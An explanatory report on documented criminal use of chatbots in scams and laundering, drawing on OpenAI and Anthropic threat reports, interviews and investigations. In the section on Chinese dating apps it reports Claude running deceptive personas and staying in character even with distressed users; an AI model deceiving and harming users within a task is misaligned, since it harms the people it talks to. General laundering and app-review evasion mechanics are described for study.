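# Documented criminal use of chatbots in money laundering and the handling of scam proceeds

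## How scam money is laundered, and what counts as evidence of chatbot use

Money laundering means hiding where criminal proceeds came from, who owns them or where they are going. Online scams depend on it because a victim's payment leaves a record at a bank or on a blockchain, the shared ledger of a cryptocurrency's transfers. A scammer who left the money where it landed would risk losing it as soon as the victim complained, so scam operators pay specialists to move it quickly and through many hands.

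Some people in the scam business also use chatbots. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a conversational product that runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text or code from a prompt. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 insiders of scam operations about AI from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 reported the use of ChatGPT in daily work, and they described routinely using it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies to victims. Other people usually move the money afterwards, and this finding doesn't establish whether they use chatbots too.

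### The path of a payment

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) divides laundering into three stages. Placement moves the funds away from direct association with the crime. Layering disguises the trail, usually by sending the funds through many transactions. Integration makes the money available to the criminal from what looks like a legitimate source. This model fits drug cash best, because someone has to get the banknotes into a bank. Scam proceeds often start inside the banking system, so the main question at placement is whose account receives them. UNODC notes that in real cases the stages can merge, repeat or be skipped.

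Four groups carry out scams and launder the proceeds. The scam crew finds victims and talks them into paying. It often works from a scam compound, a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud at scale. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, the technical infrastructure, management and laundering.

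A money mule is a person whose account or wallet receives and passes on criminal funds, knowingly or not. According to Luxembourg Police (2026), mules are often young people who meet their recruiters on social media or through casual acquaintances, forward the money or hand it over in cash, and keep a commission. The European criminal law journal eucrim reports that one police operation across 27 countries identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters. That is about 57 mules for each recruiter. A shell company can also act as a mule. Many mules know what they are doing. A January 2026 study of laundering networks by the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis, republished by Asia Times, found recruitment advertisements warning that the account holder bears all the legal consequences.

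The third group is the brokers, who connect crews with mules. The New York Times called them matchmakers in a March 2025 investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. The fourth group is the cash-out services, which turn cryptocurrency into money a scam boss can spend.

Suppose a woman in the United States sends $10,000 to what she believes is an investment platform. The matchmaker usually charges 15% for an American scam, according to the NZ Herald text, and this covers both himself and his mules. The split of that 15% and the cash-out fee below are invented for illustration.

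| Step | Who does the work | Stage | Illustrative fee | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim pays into the account she was given | Scam crew | Placement | None | $10,000 |
| The account holder receives the money and forwards it | Money mule | Placement | $400 | $9,600 |
| Someone finds the account holder and keeps him in line | Mule recruiter | Placement | $100 | $9,500 |
| The money crosses further accounts and wallets and becomes cryptocurrency | Laundering broker and his mules | Layering | $1,000 | $8,500 |
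| The cryptocurrency becomes ordinary money | Cash-out service | Integration | $200 | $8,300 |

The laundering begins before the victim pays. The scam boss agrees terms with the broker, the broker finds a mule, and the crew gives the victim the mule's account details as if they belonged to the platform. Once her transfer arrives, the mule moves it to another account and eventually buys tether, a cryptocurrency whose price tracks the dollar. He takes a cut and sends the rest to the broker, who also takes a cut and delivers $8,500 in tether to the boss. A cash-out service then exchanges this for $8,300. Integration is complete only when the money has a plausible origin, such as a business or a property sale. A lot of scam money never gets that far, because the boss spends it on wages, rent and protection.

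If the victim buys cryptocurrency herself, she sends it to a mule's wallet, and the mule's bank account isn't used. The rest of the route can stay the same.

Actual prices vary a lot. Launderers charge up to 60% to clean money in China, where the authorities have arrested thousands of people since 2020. They charge more for money from scammers who pose as officials, because the victims are more likely to call the police. The route is fairly realistic. In a US criminal case described by Commsrisk, a telecoms risk news site, launderers converted victims' payments from a company account into tether and sent it to a wallet in Cambodia. The wallet's controllers split it among the people running several scam compounds.

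### The tools of layering

The broker's part of the table does not show most of the technical work. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly cybercrime assessment, describes the main tools in general terms. A mixer combines cryptocurrency from many users so that observers cannot easily match senders with receivers. A bridge moves assets from one blockchain to another and has many legitimate users. Chain-hopping means moving funds between blockchains, often over bridges, to make tracing harder. An off-ramp is any service that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money, such as an exchange or a desk that pays out cash.

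Brokers and crews find each other on guarantee marketplaces, which are escrow markets, mostly on messaging apps, where vendors sell laundering and other services to scam operators. The marketplace holds a deposit from the broker or mule, and the crew can claim against that deposit if either runs off with the proceeds. The best known was Huione Guarantee in Cambodia. Cambodia has since shut Huione down (The New York Times, December 2025), but vendors advertise on several marketplaces at once, and the trade has continued. Chainalysis counted $16.1 billion passing through Chinese-language laundering networks in 2025.

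### Four technologies under one word

In reports on this trade, "AI" often refers to largely unrelated tools. A language model produces text or code. An image generator produces pictures, which could include a forged document or a portrait of someone who does not exist. A face-swap tool puts one person's face on another's during a video call. Ordinary automation follows fixed rules and needs no AI.

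Evidence that criminals used one kind of AI tool doesn't show that they used another. A Chainalysis fraud specialist quoted in the NZ Herald says AI has made it easier to create the fake identities that some mules use to open accounts. That may well be right, but it doesn't specify which tool made the identities, and a forged portrait is not evidence that anyone consulted a chatbot.

Automation is most easily confused with chatbot use in laundering itself. Some vendors sell openly tainted cryptocurrency at a discount, and Chainalysis found that these "Black U" services cleared very large transfers in 1.6 minutes on average in the last quarter of 2025. At several of them, the customer enters an amount and a destination address, and the system makes the swap. An ordinary program can do this without a chatbot. Mule networks still run largely by hand, with recruits handling transactions on their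 own accounts in real time.

Gressel and colleagues distinguish the categories more clearly than most. They class face, voice and language tools as routine, a label they use for tools reported in at least 75% of their 34 interviews. Attempts to automate conversations appeared in fewer than 35%.

Some products fit more than one category, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and also ran an automated chatbot. ChatGPT can also generate images, so "the scammers used ChatGPT" can refer to a translation or to a forged image. The useful detail is the task, which often can't be determined from the product's name.

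### Three grades of evidence

Claims about criminal chatbot use fall into three categories, based on the evidence behind them. Direct observation means the evidence comes from the model's logs, seized material, court records or participants. Inference means someone concluded that AI was used from transaction patterns, purchases or the look of the output. Expectation means someone said criminals could or will use AI but cited no actual case.

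OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is an example of direct observation. The company found a Cambodia-based network using ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and banned its accounts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, places the network in the border city of Poipet and quotes OpenAI as saying that its models helped to run fake personas, translate messages, create promotional content and "assist with day-to-day operations." The last phrase could cover bookkeeping or payments, or neither, so the report does not establish that the network used ChatGPT to launder money.

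Chainalysis collected laundering advertisements so alike in wording and structure that it suspected common ownership or close cooperation among the vendors. The similarity would be weak grounds for inferring that a chatbot wrote the advertisements, because vendors who copy a template from each other would produce the same pattern. A payment from a scam wallet to a seller of AI software is stronger evidence, since it shows that somebody wanted the product, but it does not show what the buyer did with it.

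Europol predicts in its closing chapter that fraud networks will replace labour-intensive operations with an "autonomous digital workforce." The forecast may prove correct, but it cannot count as a record of use because Europol names no network or incident. Present-tense claims that cite no case call for the same caution, since readers cannot check them either.

### Who can see what

AI developers can observe chatbot use most directly, because they can examine what a user typed and what the model answered. They usually cannot see what happens to the text once the user copies it into a messaging app or a bank form, and they cannot follow the money unless the user mentions it. They also see only their own products, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that criminals may use different models at different points in an operation. A developer may need outside help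 even on its own platform, as in the Poipet inquiry, which began with a lead from WhatsApp.

Some of what developers publish is inference. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) places networks "likely" in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and describes what "appear to be" attempts to defraud people. The hedges are sensible because 30 of the 34 insiders in the interview study mentioned instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which masks the user's location. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and developers choose which cases to publish.

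Blockchain analytics firms can trace the amount, time and route of transfers on public ledgers, and they attach names to wallets where they can. Their measurements depend on which wallets they have identified. Their data largely excludes bank transfers, cash and whatever was on the launderer's screen, including any chatbot use. Chainalysis says it could not establish even the nationality of mule operators from their Telegram posts alone.

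Police could in principle connect chatbot use to laundering, because a seized phone may hold both a chatbot history and a banking app. Financial authorities can add account records and banks' reports of suspicious transactions, though these seldom show what software the account's owner used. Police evidence covers only people who were caught, and much of it stays out of public view until trial, if there is one. Public assessments also summarize it heavily. Europol draws mainly on criminal intelligence, most of it qualitative, from major investigations it supported in 2025. Such evidence can establish that a practice exists, but not reliably how common it is. Service providers have also often deleted the data by the time investigators ask for it.

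Journalists and academic researchers who interview participants can learn things that logs don't record, such as why a crew uses a tool for one job and avoids it for another. The New York Times reporters spoke to nearly half a dozen scammers and launderers and obtained internal documents from Huione, but the documents weren't tied to any one scam or victim. Gressel and colleagues reached 145 insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts. Of those, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, who had little reason to see the laundering. The other 30 were senior people, who included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers and AI specialists as well as launderers.

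The study's most relevant finding on laundering is that insiders consistently described running laundering pipelines, and the final extraction of money from victims, as too critical to risk delegating to automation. This is first-hand testimony, but it probably rests on a small number of people who had handled money themselves. It also concerns only delegation, so a launderer who would never let software move $8,500 might still ask a chatbot to translate a message to a mule. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect that sort of use, since the criminals OpenAI banned had repeatedly added AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it. Such help would leave no trace on a blockchain, and a developer reading the translation might have no way to tell that it concerned stolen money.

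## Chatbots in getting victims to pay

To get a victim to pay, a scammer has to write an instruction in the victim's language, invent a reason for the payment and name an account or wallet to receive it. AI developers have directly observed scammers using chatbots to word the instruction and the reason, because the conversations appear in the developers' own logs. There is much less evidence about the payments, since the logs seldom show whether anyone paid.

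### Outreach, emotion, extraction

In June 2025 OpenAI began describing scams in three steps, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the cold contact, such as a text message, an advertisement or a reply to a stranger's post. The zing creates a feeling that makes the target easier to manipulate. In the June 2025 case, which involved a fake job, that feeling was enthusiasm. By February 2026 OpenAI had widened the step to include attraction, fear of missing a deal and alarm about an unpaid bill. In the sting, the scammer takes the target's money, and may ask for it as an investment, a fee or help with an emergency.

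Scams followed this pattern long before AI, and OpenAI points to nineteenth-century swindles by letter and telegram. Dividing a scam into steps is still useful because a crew can use a chatbot in one step and not in another. In the fake-job case, ChatGPT wrote the opening text message but apparently not the stock greetings that followed on WhatsApp and Telegram. Those greetings suited any conversation, so the crew had little reason to generate new ones. It needed ChatGPT mainly once people wrote back, in half a dozen languages.

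Of the stages before the victim pays, the sting is also the one where a chatbot's use comes closest to laundering. If a scammer had ChatGPT translate the payment details in the $10,000 example, they would be pasting in a mule's account number. OpenAI does not report a scammer doing this in any of the cases below, and it does not identify who held any of the accounts or wallets that received money.

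### Fees to release money that doesn't exist

In most of the documented stings, the victim sees a fake balance of earnings or profits on a screen, tries to withdraw it and is told to pay a fee first. The fee looks small compared with the balance, and the scammer can invent another after each payment.

OpenAI described an investment scam in February 2025. The scammers apparently worked from Cambodia and used ChatGPT to write and translate short messages in Japanese, Chinese and English, aimed mostly at men over 40. They posed as young women, who usually dabbled in online investment. After some affectionate chat, the "woman" would boast of her gains and offer to guide the man through investing. ChatGPT then wrote or translated messages urging him to transfer money into a trading app. When he tried to withdraw his profits, the scammers gave an excuse, such as a fee he had to pay.

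Some of these conversations mentioned individual transactions of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether the transactions took place, but it thought that at least some targets had lost money. Other targets said it was a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone. The users also worked with cryptocurrency and foreign exchange platforms, but OpenAI lists these as tools for engaging targets. It does not describe any ChatGPT output about the money after a victim had sent it.

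A task scam applies the same trick to a job. The victim does trivial online work, sees wages build up and then has to pay to collect them. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a network that also appeared to operate from Cambodia and mainly used ChatGPT to translate between Urdu and English. The investigation began with a tip from Meta. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day for a few hours, and a "mentor" then trained the target, usually on Telegram. The job was to post five-star reviews on websites that imitated luxury brands. The target posted 25 to 35 reviews a day in a training account that showed their earnings rising.

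Before any withdrawal, the mentor asked for an "activation fee". ChatGPT's output included this demand, advice to borrow from friends or family, and warnings that a target who refused would lose the earnings. If the target seemed to have paid, the next messages contained excuses for withholding the earnings and often a request for more money. OpenAI does not give the number of victims or the total loss. It judged that the scam probably succeeded with few of its targets, since many were sceptical and mentors sometimes asked why a person had stopped replying. Judging by conversations and online reports, some people did pay. The case study contains no information about where their money went and no sign that ChatGPT helped to move it.

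The Chinese-speaking users behind the fake-job network of June 2025, which OpenAI named "Wrong Number", were again probably in Cambodia. They translated conversations to and from English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. They also generated cold-call job offers, one of which reached an OpenAI investigator's phone. The network offered suspiciously high pay of more than $5 for a single TikTok like, while some online sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand.

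Recruits to Wrong Number could lose money by paying a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, paying a "handling fee" on an investment, or buying cryptocurrency and sending it to a "merchant", expecting to be reimbursed later. In one Telegram message, the network told a potential victim to buy £20 worth of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed merchant. The merchant could have been a mule, a broker or a name for a wallet that the network controlled.

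ChatGPT may not have written even the £20 instruction. OpenAI labels several other messages from the network as ChatGPT output, but says only that the network sent this one.

A few recruits received a small payment early on to build trust, and according to public reporting that OpenAI cites, some of these companies used part of new recruits' joining fees to pay existing ones. This meant handling victims' money, but OpenAI does not connect ChatGPT with those payouts. OpenAI had limited visibility and could not estimate the network's reach. The best evidence that people paid is that some victims demanded refunds in the translated chats.

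### Missions and the "kill"

The fake dating agency that targeted young Indonesian men combined a romance scam with a task scam. OpenAI, which named the case "Date Bait", banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer of its API, which lets software send requests to a model automatically. The activity very likely came from Cambodia. In a few cases, users said outright what they did, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

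Paid social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot offered a choice of women and relationships, then sent the man to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated software. He then joined a dating platform that displayed AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on bonuses and prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over.

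The mentor gave the victim a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition or putting down a hotel deposit. He paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to continue. They called the final and largest payment the "kill" and justified it as a "compensation settlement" or a "verification deposit". When a victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case as closed.

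One scammer gave ChatGPT a letter that demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error and promised a bonus of 39.86 million. OpenAI's caption converts the demand to $12,000, but this looks like a mistake for about $1,200.

The scammers automated much of the early work in this scam, while people with a chatbot available handled the payments. That fits Gressel and colleagues' finding that scammers are reluctant to automate the final step of taking victims' money.

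In this case, ChatGPT came closer than in any other OpenAI case here to money that victims had already sent. The scammers asked it to analyse financial accounts and to produce daily reports that assigned each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much of the target's remaining money they could take at the end. The accounts may have recorded money that had already arrived, but OpenAI does not say whose accounts they were or what the scammers wanted to learn. A chatbot could help a crew keep the records it needs to settle with its launderers, but analysing those records doesn't move the funds or hide where they came from.

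OpenAI estimates that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Judging by their messages, the scammers dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI also considers the targeted advertisements a key driver of engagement. The takings therefore can't be used to measure uplift, meaning how much better the scammers did with a model than they would have without one.

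### Charging victims twice

People who have lost money to one scam are promising targets for another because they want the money back. In the case OpenAI calls "False Witness", users who were very likely in Cambodia posed as lawyers who recover such losses. They created content for at least six fake law firms and impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Most often they used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also used some accounts to make fake bar association cards and attorney registration records.

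The "lawyers" promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything, then said the money was available and asked for a 15% "service fee" before releasing it. This fee is separate from the matchmaker's 15% in the earlier example. If the woman who lost $10,000 to the fake investment platform hired one of these firms and it calculated its fee on the whole sum, she would lose another $1,500. Other targets had to pay a consultation fee or a deposit to activate an account.

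The scammers used ChatGPT to draft messages that told targets to send cryptocurrency and return screenshots of the transaction confirmations. The Poipet network, which OpenAI disrupted in 2026, also demanded screenshots after collecting deposits, activation fees and fictitious fines.

OpenAI does not explain what the screenshots were for. One likely reason is that crews often don't control the account that receives the money. They can see from a screenshot that a transfer is on its way and how much the broker should pass on. With cryptocurrency, they could look up the receiving wallet on the public ledger, but a screenshot also helps them work out which victim paid. A chatbot that can read images could in principle match the screenshots with incoming funds, but OpenAI reports only that crews used ChatGPT to help ask for them.

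The fake law firms also used ChatGPT to write confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. If victims stayed silent, launderers would have longer to move the money before a bank or the police reacted. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT had a part in what happened to the cryptocurrency after victims sent it.

The scammers' inputs suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this. There is stronger outside evidence that the scam was real, because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms publicly warned about it. The FBI said the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

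### A bot for romance scammers

The users in these cases went to a chatbot directly or connected their own software to it, but others can buy the same help from a middleman. Anthropic (2025), the US company that develops the Claude models, described a Telegram bot that its sellers marketed specifically for romance scams. The bot gave customers access to several AI models. Its sellers advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies, and the bot used other companies' models to improve profile pictures. The service was mostly in Chinese and supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

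The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. These were customers, not victims, and Anthropic does not estimate how many of them ran scams or how much money they took. Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher.

The bot offered replies for various stages of a romance scam, which could have included the request for money. In the one exchange that Anthropic published, which looks much more innocent, a customer asks for a compliment to send to a potential victim. Anthropic presents this case alongside others as part of a fraud supply chain that runs through to "monetization", but its description of the bot mentions no payment instruction, receiving account or loss. It would take an experiment to show whether such replies make people more likely to pay, and the case study doesn't include one. It also provides no evidence that Claude's output was used to obtain payments or handle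 the proceeds.

### Dating apps that charge for conversation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that built the charge into its software, whereas scammers in the cases so far had to ask for money. The studio used Claude both to build more than 20 dating apps and to run the fictitious people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. It aimed the apps mainly at users in the United States. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

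About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio recruited them as gig workers and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow-back. They did what Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera, which made the other profiles more believable. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies to each message, so a worker only had to tap one. If no real person was available, the software could play a recorded "video". It also invented likes and visitors and kept track of users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

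The studio told Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or calls, and to lead each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. The input Claude received looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion product. Anthropic says no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. In a few sampled exchanges, including some where a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but its reply stayed in character.

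Messages and matches used up a quota, and users bought in-app coins to refill it. The apps also contained a browser that sent payments to processors outside the app stores. The studio could control this browser from its server and hide it while Apple or Google reviewed an app. A separate set of screens appeared only during review. The studio also varied the names in the code so that the stores would not recognize the apps as near-copies.

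Claude's documented part in the payment design is smaller than its part in the conversations:

| Part of the design | Purpose | AI role that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| The apps as a whole | Offer the same service under more than 20 names | The studio built them with Claude |
| Persona conversations | Keep users chatting, which used up their quota | Claude ran them |
| Suggested replies | Let gig workers answer with one tap | A smaller model from another company wrote them |
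| Quota and coins | Turn messages and matches into charges | None specified |
| In-app browser | Send payments to outside processors | None specified |
| Remote control of the browser | Hide the payment route during review | None specified |

Claude may well have written some of the payment code, since it helped build the apps that contained it. But Anthropic describes the coins and the browser without saying who or what produced them, and the studio's programmers could have written them or taken them from an existing product. Ordinary software took the payments. The direct evidence of Claude's role is that its messages used up the quota, which gave people a reason to pay.

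In CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*, Max Aurel, a logistics worker in Chicago, said he received a video call from a woman less than a minute after joining Romi, one of the apps that Anthropic named. The call stopped after two minutes, and the app prompted him to buy credits. He paid $2 and asked for the woman's phone number, but a notice in the app said such requests were forbidden. He deleted Romi after half a day. CNA could not establish which of his contacts were AI and which were people, so it isn't certain that Claude's messages played any part in his payment.

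People also disagree about whether this is a scam in the usual sense. Ma Rui, a technology analyst who spoke to CNA, distinguished apps that keep people paying to chat from schemes that take $20,000 of someone's retirement savings. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance found the apps more troubling because the deception was part of the product. Anthropic classes the network as fraud, which seems reasonable, since customers paid to meet people and three in four profiles weren't people. But many small coin purchases would leave a very different financial trail from one large transfer to a money mule.

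Coin sales could also need less laundering, because money from an app already looks like business income, which is what integration is supposed to achieve. Hiding the browser during review concealed the payment route from Apple and Google, but not necessarily the origin of the money from a bank. Legitimate developers also use outside processors, often to avoid the stores' commissions. Anthropic does not accuse the studio of laundering, identify the processors, or say who owned the accounts behind them.

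凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, adds that no independent party has verified Anthropic's findings, and that Anthropic did not disclose how much users lost or whether any of them went to the police. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details of the apps to Apple and Google. Those companies could check the apps and any purchases made through their own stores, but the outside processors would hold the records of payments made through the hidden browser.

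## Chatbots in running the scam organisation's office

A scam compound involves a lot of ordinary office work. Someone has to recruit workers, deal with their visas, assign them desks and beds, and calculate what each has earned and owes. Language differences make all of this harder. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, describes compounds, overwhelmingly run by Chinese criminal syndicates, that employ people from dozens of countries.

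OpenAI has directly observed scam networks using ChatGPT for this work. Some of it involves money, which makes it easy to mistake for laundering.

### The Poipet network

The most detailed example is the Poipet network, which OpenAI described on 31 July 2026. Following the lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI found a coordinated group of accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet, in Banteay Meanchey province. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) places the network in Preah Sihanouk province, but OpenAI's report is the better authority. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) also places it in Poipet.

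The network ran several scams at once and often blended them. Some users posed as romantic partners and then introduced a fake investment in cryptocurrency or spot gold, which is gold traded at the current price for prompt delivery. Others kept up long romantic conversations, offered fake winnings from gambling platforms, or posed as police officers and demanded fines for serious crimes. OpenAI thinks such groups use whichever story seems most likely to work.

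The users also generated images of forged passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and gambling screens. OpenAI presents these forgeries as part of how the network deceived its targets. A legal notice could make a false police officer more convincing, and a stock-purchase confirmation could persuade a victim that his money had bought shares. The same confirmation might also help a launderer explain a large deposit to a bank, but OpenAI does not report anyone showing any of the forgeries to a bank.

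Some users did administrative work. They drafted internal announcements and kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They also translated messages between staff and discussions about work permits, visa overstays and recruitment incentives.

Users created recruitment advertisements for social media with ChatGPT. The advertisements offered "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals, accommodation, visas and work permits included. According to The Hacker News, they targeted people in Bangladesh and India and promised a base salary of $800, plus $100 for full attendance.

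Some of the people doing this work may not have been free to leave. Conversations in the network covered apparent detention and escape attempts, and whether people whom traffickers had forced to run scams could face prosecution. OpenAI says it cannot determine any individual's circumstances from these conversations. They fit public reporting on compounds that hold workers through debt, where records of loan repayments are also a means of control.

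OpenAI does not know how much victims lost in total. Judging by the scammers' own communications, the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets across all its scams, though not all of them necessarily paid. Users mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those claims. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned or how many users did administrative work, so the case shows that a scam network used ChatGPT in its office, but not how much the office relied on it.

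### Earlier cases from Myanmar, Cambodia and Nigeria

OpenAI had reported similar office work in October 2025, at a scam centre highly likely to be in Myanmar. The centre used ChatGPT to organize schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage "financial accounts". Some operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. The dormitory assignments suggest that the same organisation housed its workers and ran the fraud.

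The Cambodian and Nigerian networks in the same report mainly used ChatGPT for correspondence, translation, website and social media content, and basic research. Several of these tasks resembled marketing or personnel work at a legitimate company, but here they served the scam directly. One Cambodian network had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for the invented employees of fake trading firms. Another used it to translate an entire group conversation from Chinese at once. The conversation was between an invented "investment expert" and several invented "investors", and was meant to impress anyone who joined the group. When WhatsApp banned the network's groups, the users generated messages that blamed a competitor for falsely reporting them.

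The Nigerian network asked for step-by-step advice on reaching wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertisements. It also wanted to mask its location and avoid the platforms' restrictions. Its users asked ChatGPT to check their proposed advertisements against a platform's public terms of service. Many honest advertisers make the same request, so that exchange alone would not have exposed the network.

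The October evidence for office administration comes only from the Myanmar centre. The practice is probably more common than one case suggests. In its Poipet report, OpenAI says it had seen administrative use in past scam networks, and the fake dating agency in Cambodia produced daily internal reports on its targets. But across the October cases, most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved simple tasks such as translation.

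### What people inside the compounds saw

Former workers confirm that compounds used ChatGPT, but they mostly describe using it to talk to victims. The fullest testimony is in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025). Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, said an agency promised him a customer service job in Bangkok, but captors took him to KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He spent four months there in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, and many of them used the free version of ChatGPT.

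Okindo's job was to persuade American estate agents to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments. He posed as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer and used ChatGPT to sound American. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used its answer. His bosses supplied a script for each day of the week-long scam and expected him to get at least two agents a day to deposit money. He said the bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons.

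Reuters could not verify his whole account. An anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his account broadly matched what about a dozen other forced labourers had told Reuters. Two Burmese men also described using ChatGPT in other compounds. One of them, a romance scammer, used it to write poems and flirtatious messages and said he could woo dozens of people at a time.

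Okindo knew that the "trading platform" was an account belonging to the scammers, but he says nothing more about the money. Like most of the low-level workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, he would have had little reason to see the payroll or the payments to a broker, so his not mentioning chatbots in office work is weak evidence that they weren't used there.

The Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), a joint investigation with the US television programme Frontline, is based on tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers. One of them, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift at a compound in Myanmar. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. Most of them probably received little more than an opening message.

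Koorimannil used software built with American AI models. The investigation found that such software, based mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, let scammers work in dozens of languages and let their bosses monitor them. OpenAI banned three accounts after the reporters shared their findings.

Di Girolamo, who worked with the Associated Press, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and then examined the code and marketing of the tools they used. A program called KT Smart Translation lets workers write to targets in more than 100 languages through ChatGPT, Google Translate or two other services. It records the conversations, and an overseer can have them translated into Chinese at any time. Bosses can therefore hire workers whose language they don't speak and still read everything the workers write.

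A second tool, CloudSeven, recorded employees' hours, took random screenshots of their desktops and produced AI-generated reports on their behaviour. Its code could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, including OpenAI and Claude. But a separate file handled the monitoring, and Di Girolamo could not determine which of the models that file used, if any. The list of models therefore does not establish that ChatGPT or Claude was used to monitor trafficked workers.

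The evidence is a little better for SCRM Champion, from the same supplier, 007TG. This program put a worker's conversations from 15 platforms on one screen and was advertised as producing performance reports on staff. It also offered sentiment analysis, which tracks changes in a target's mood. Di Girolamo thinks these functions probably ran on OpenAI's models. A manager could use them to see which workers were winning over their targets, and could pass a promising victim from one worker to another.

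The sellers marketed these programs as tools for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* notes that they have legitimate uses. The code is good evidence of what the programs could do, and the interviews are good evidence that scammers had them. It is less clear how often managers read the reports. 007TG shut down in December 2025.

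### Whose money the records concern

Like the dating agency's financial accounts, a scam office's records can involve criminal money without hiding where it came from. Suppose a recrui​t at Poipet earns the advertised $900 in a month, and the compound deducts $250 for a loan and $100 as a fine (both deductions are hypothetical), leaving him $550. ChatGPT could do the sum and translate the payslip for him. The compound kept the other $350, so that money hasn't gone through anyone else's account. His wages may well come from victims' money, but the payslip doesn't disguise that.

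OpenAI describes the loans as debts and repayments in the administration of workers, which points to debt bondage rather than laundering. Launderers can use a sham loan to give money a false origin, but the network would then have to present the loan to somebody, such as a bank, as the source of its funds.

Sorted by what they concern, the records and documents in the two main cases look like this:

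| Record or document | Case | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Debts, salary deductions, fines and loan repayments | Poipet | Staff |
| Discussions of permits, visas and recruitment incentives | Poipet | Staff |
| Schedules, desks and dormitory places | Myanmar | Staff |
| Screenshots of transfers | Poipet | Victims' payments |
| Forged stock-purchase confirmations | Poipet | Probably victims' supposed investments |
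| "Financial accounts" | Myanmar | Not specified |

OpenAI does not describe any of these as a record of an onward transfer, such as a payment from a mule to a broker or from a broker to a scam boss.

The screenshots came from the victims. The Hacker News reverses this, saying the scammers gave fake screenshots to their targets, which would have helped deceive the victims but not track incoming money.

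The Myanmar centre's "financial accounts" are the most ambiguous item. They could be a canteen budget, the payroll, a list of victims' deposits or the bank accounts of money mules. Only the last would come close to layering, and that would depend on whether ChatGPT suggested where to send the money next or only totalled the balances. OpenAI mentions the accounts in the same sentence as the schedules and dormitories and calls all of it day-to-day business, so they were probably routine bookkeeping, though the other readings are possible.

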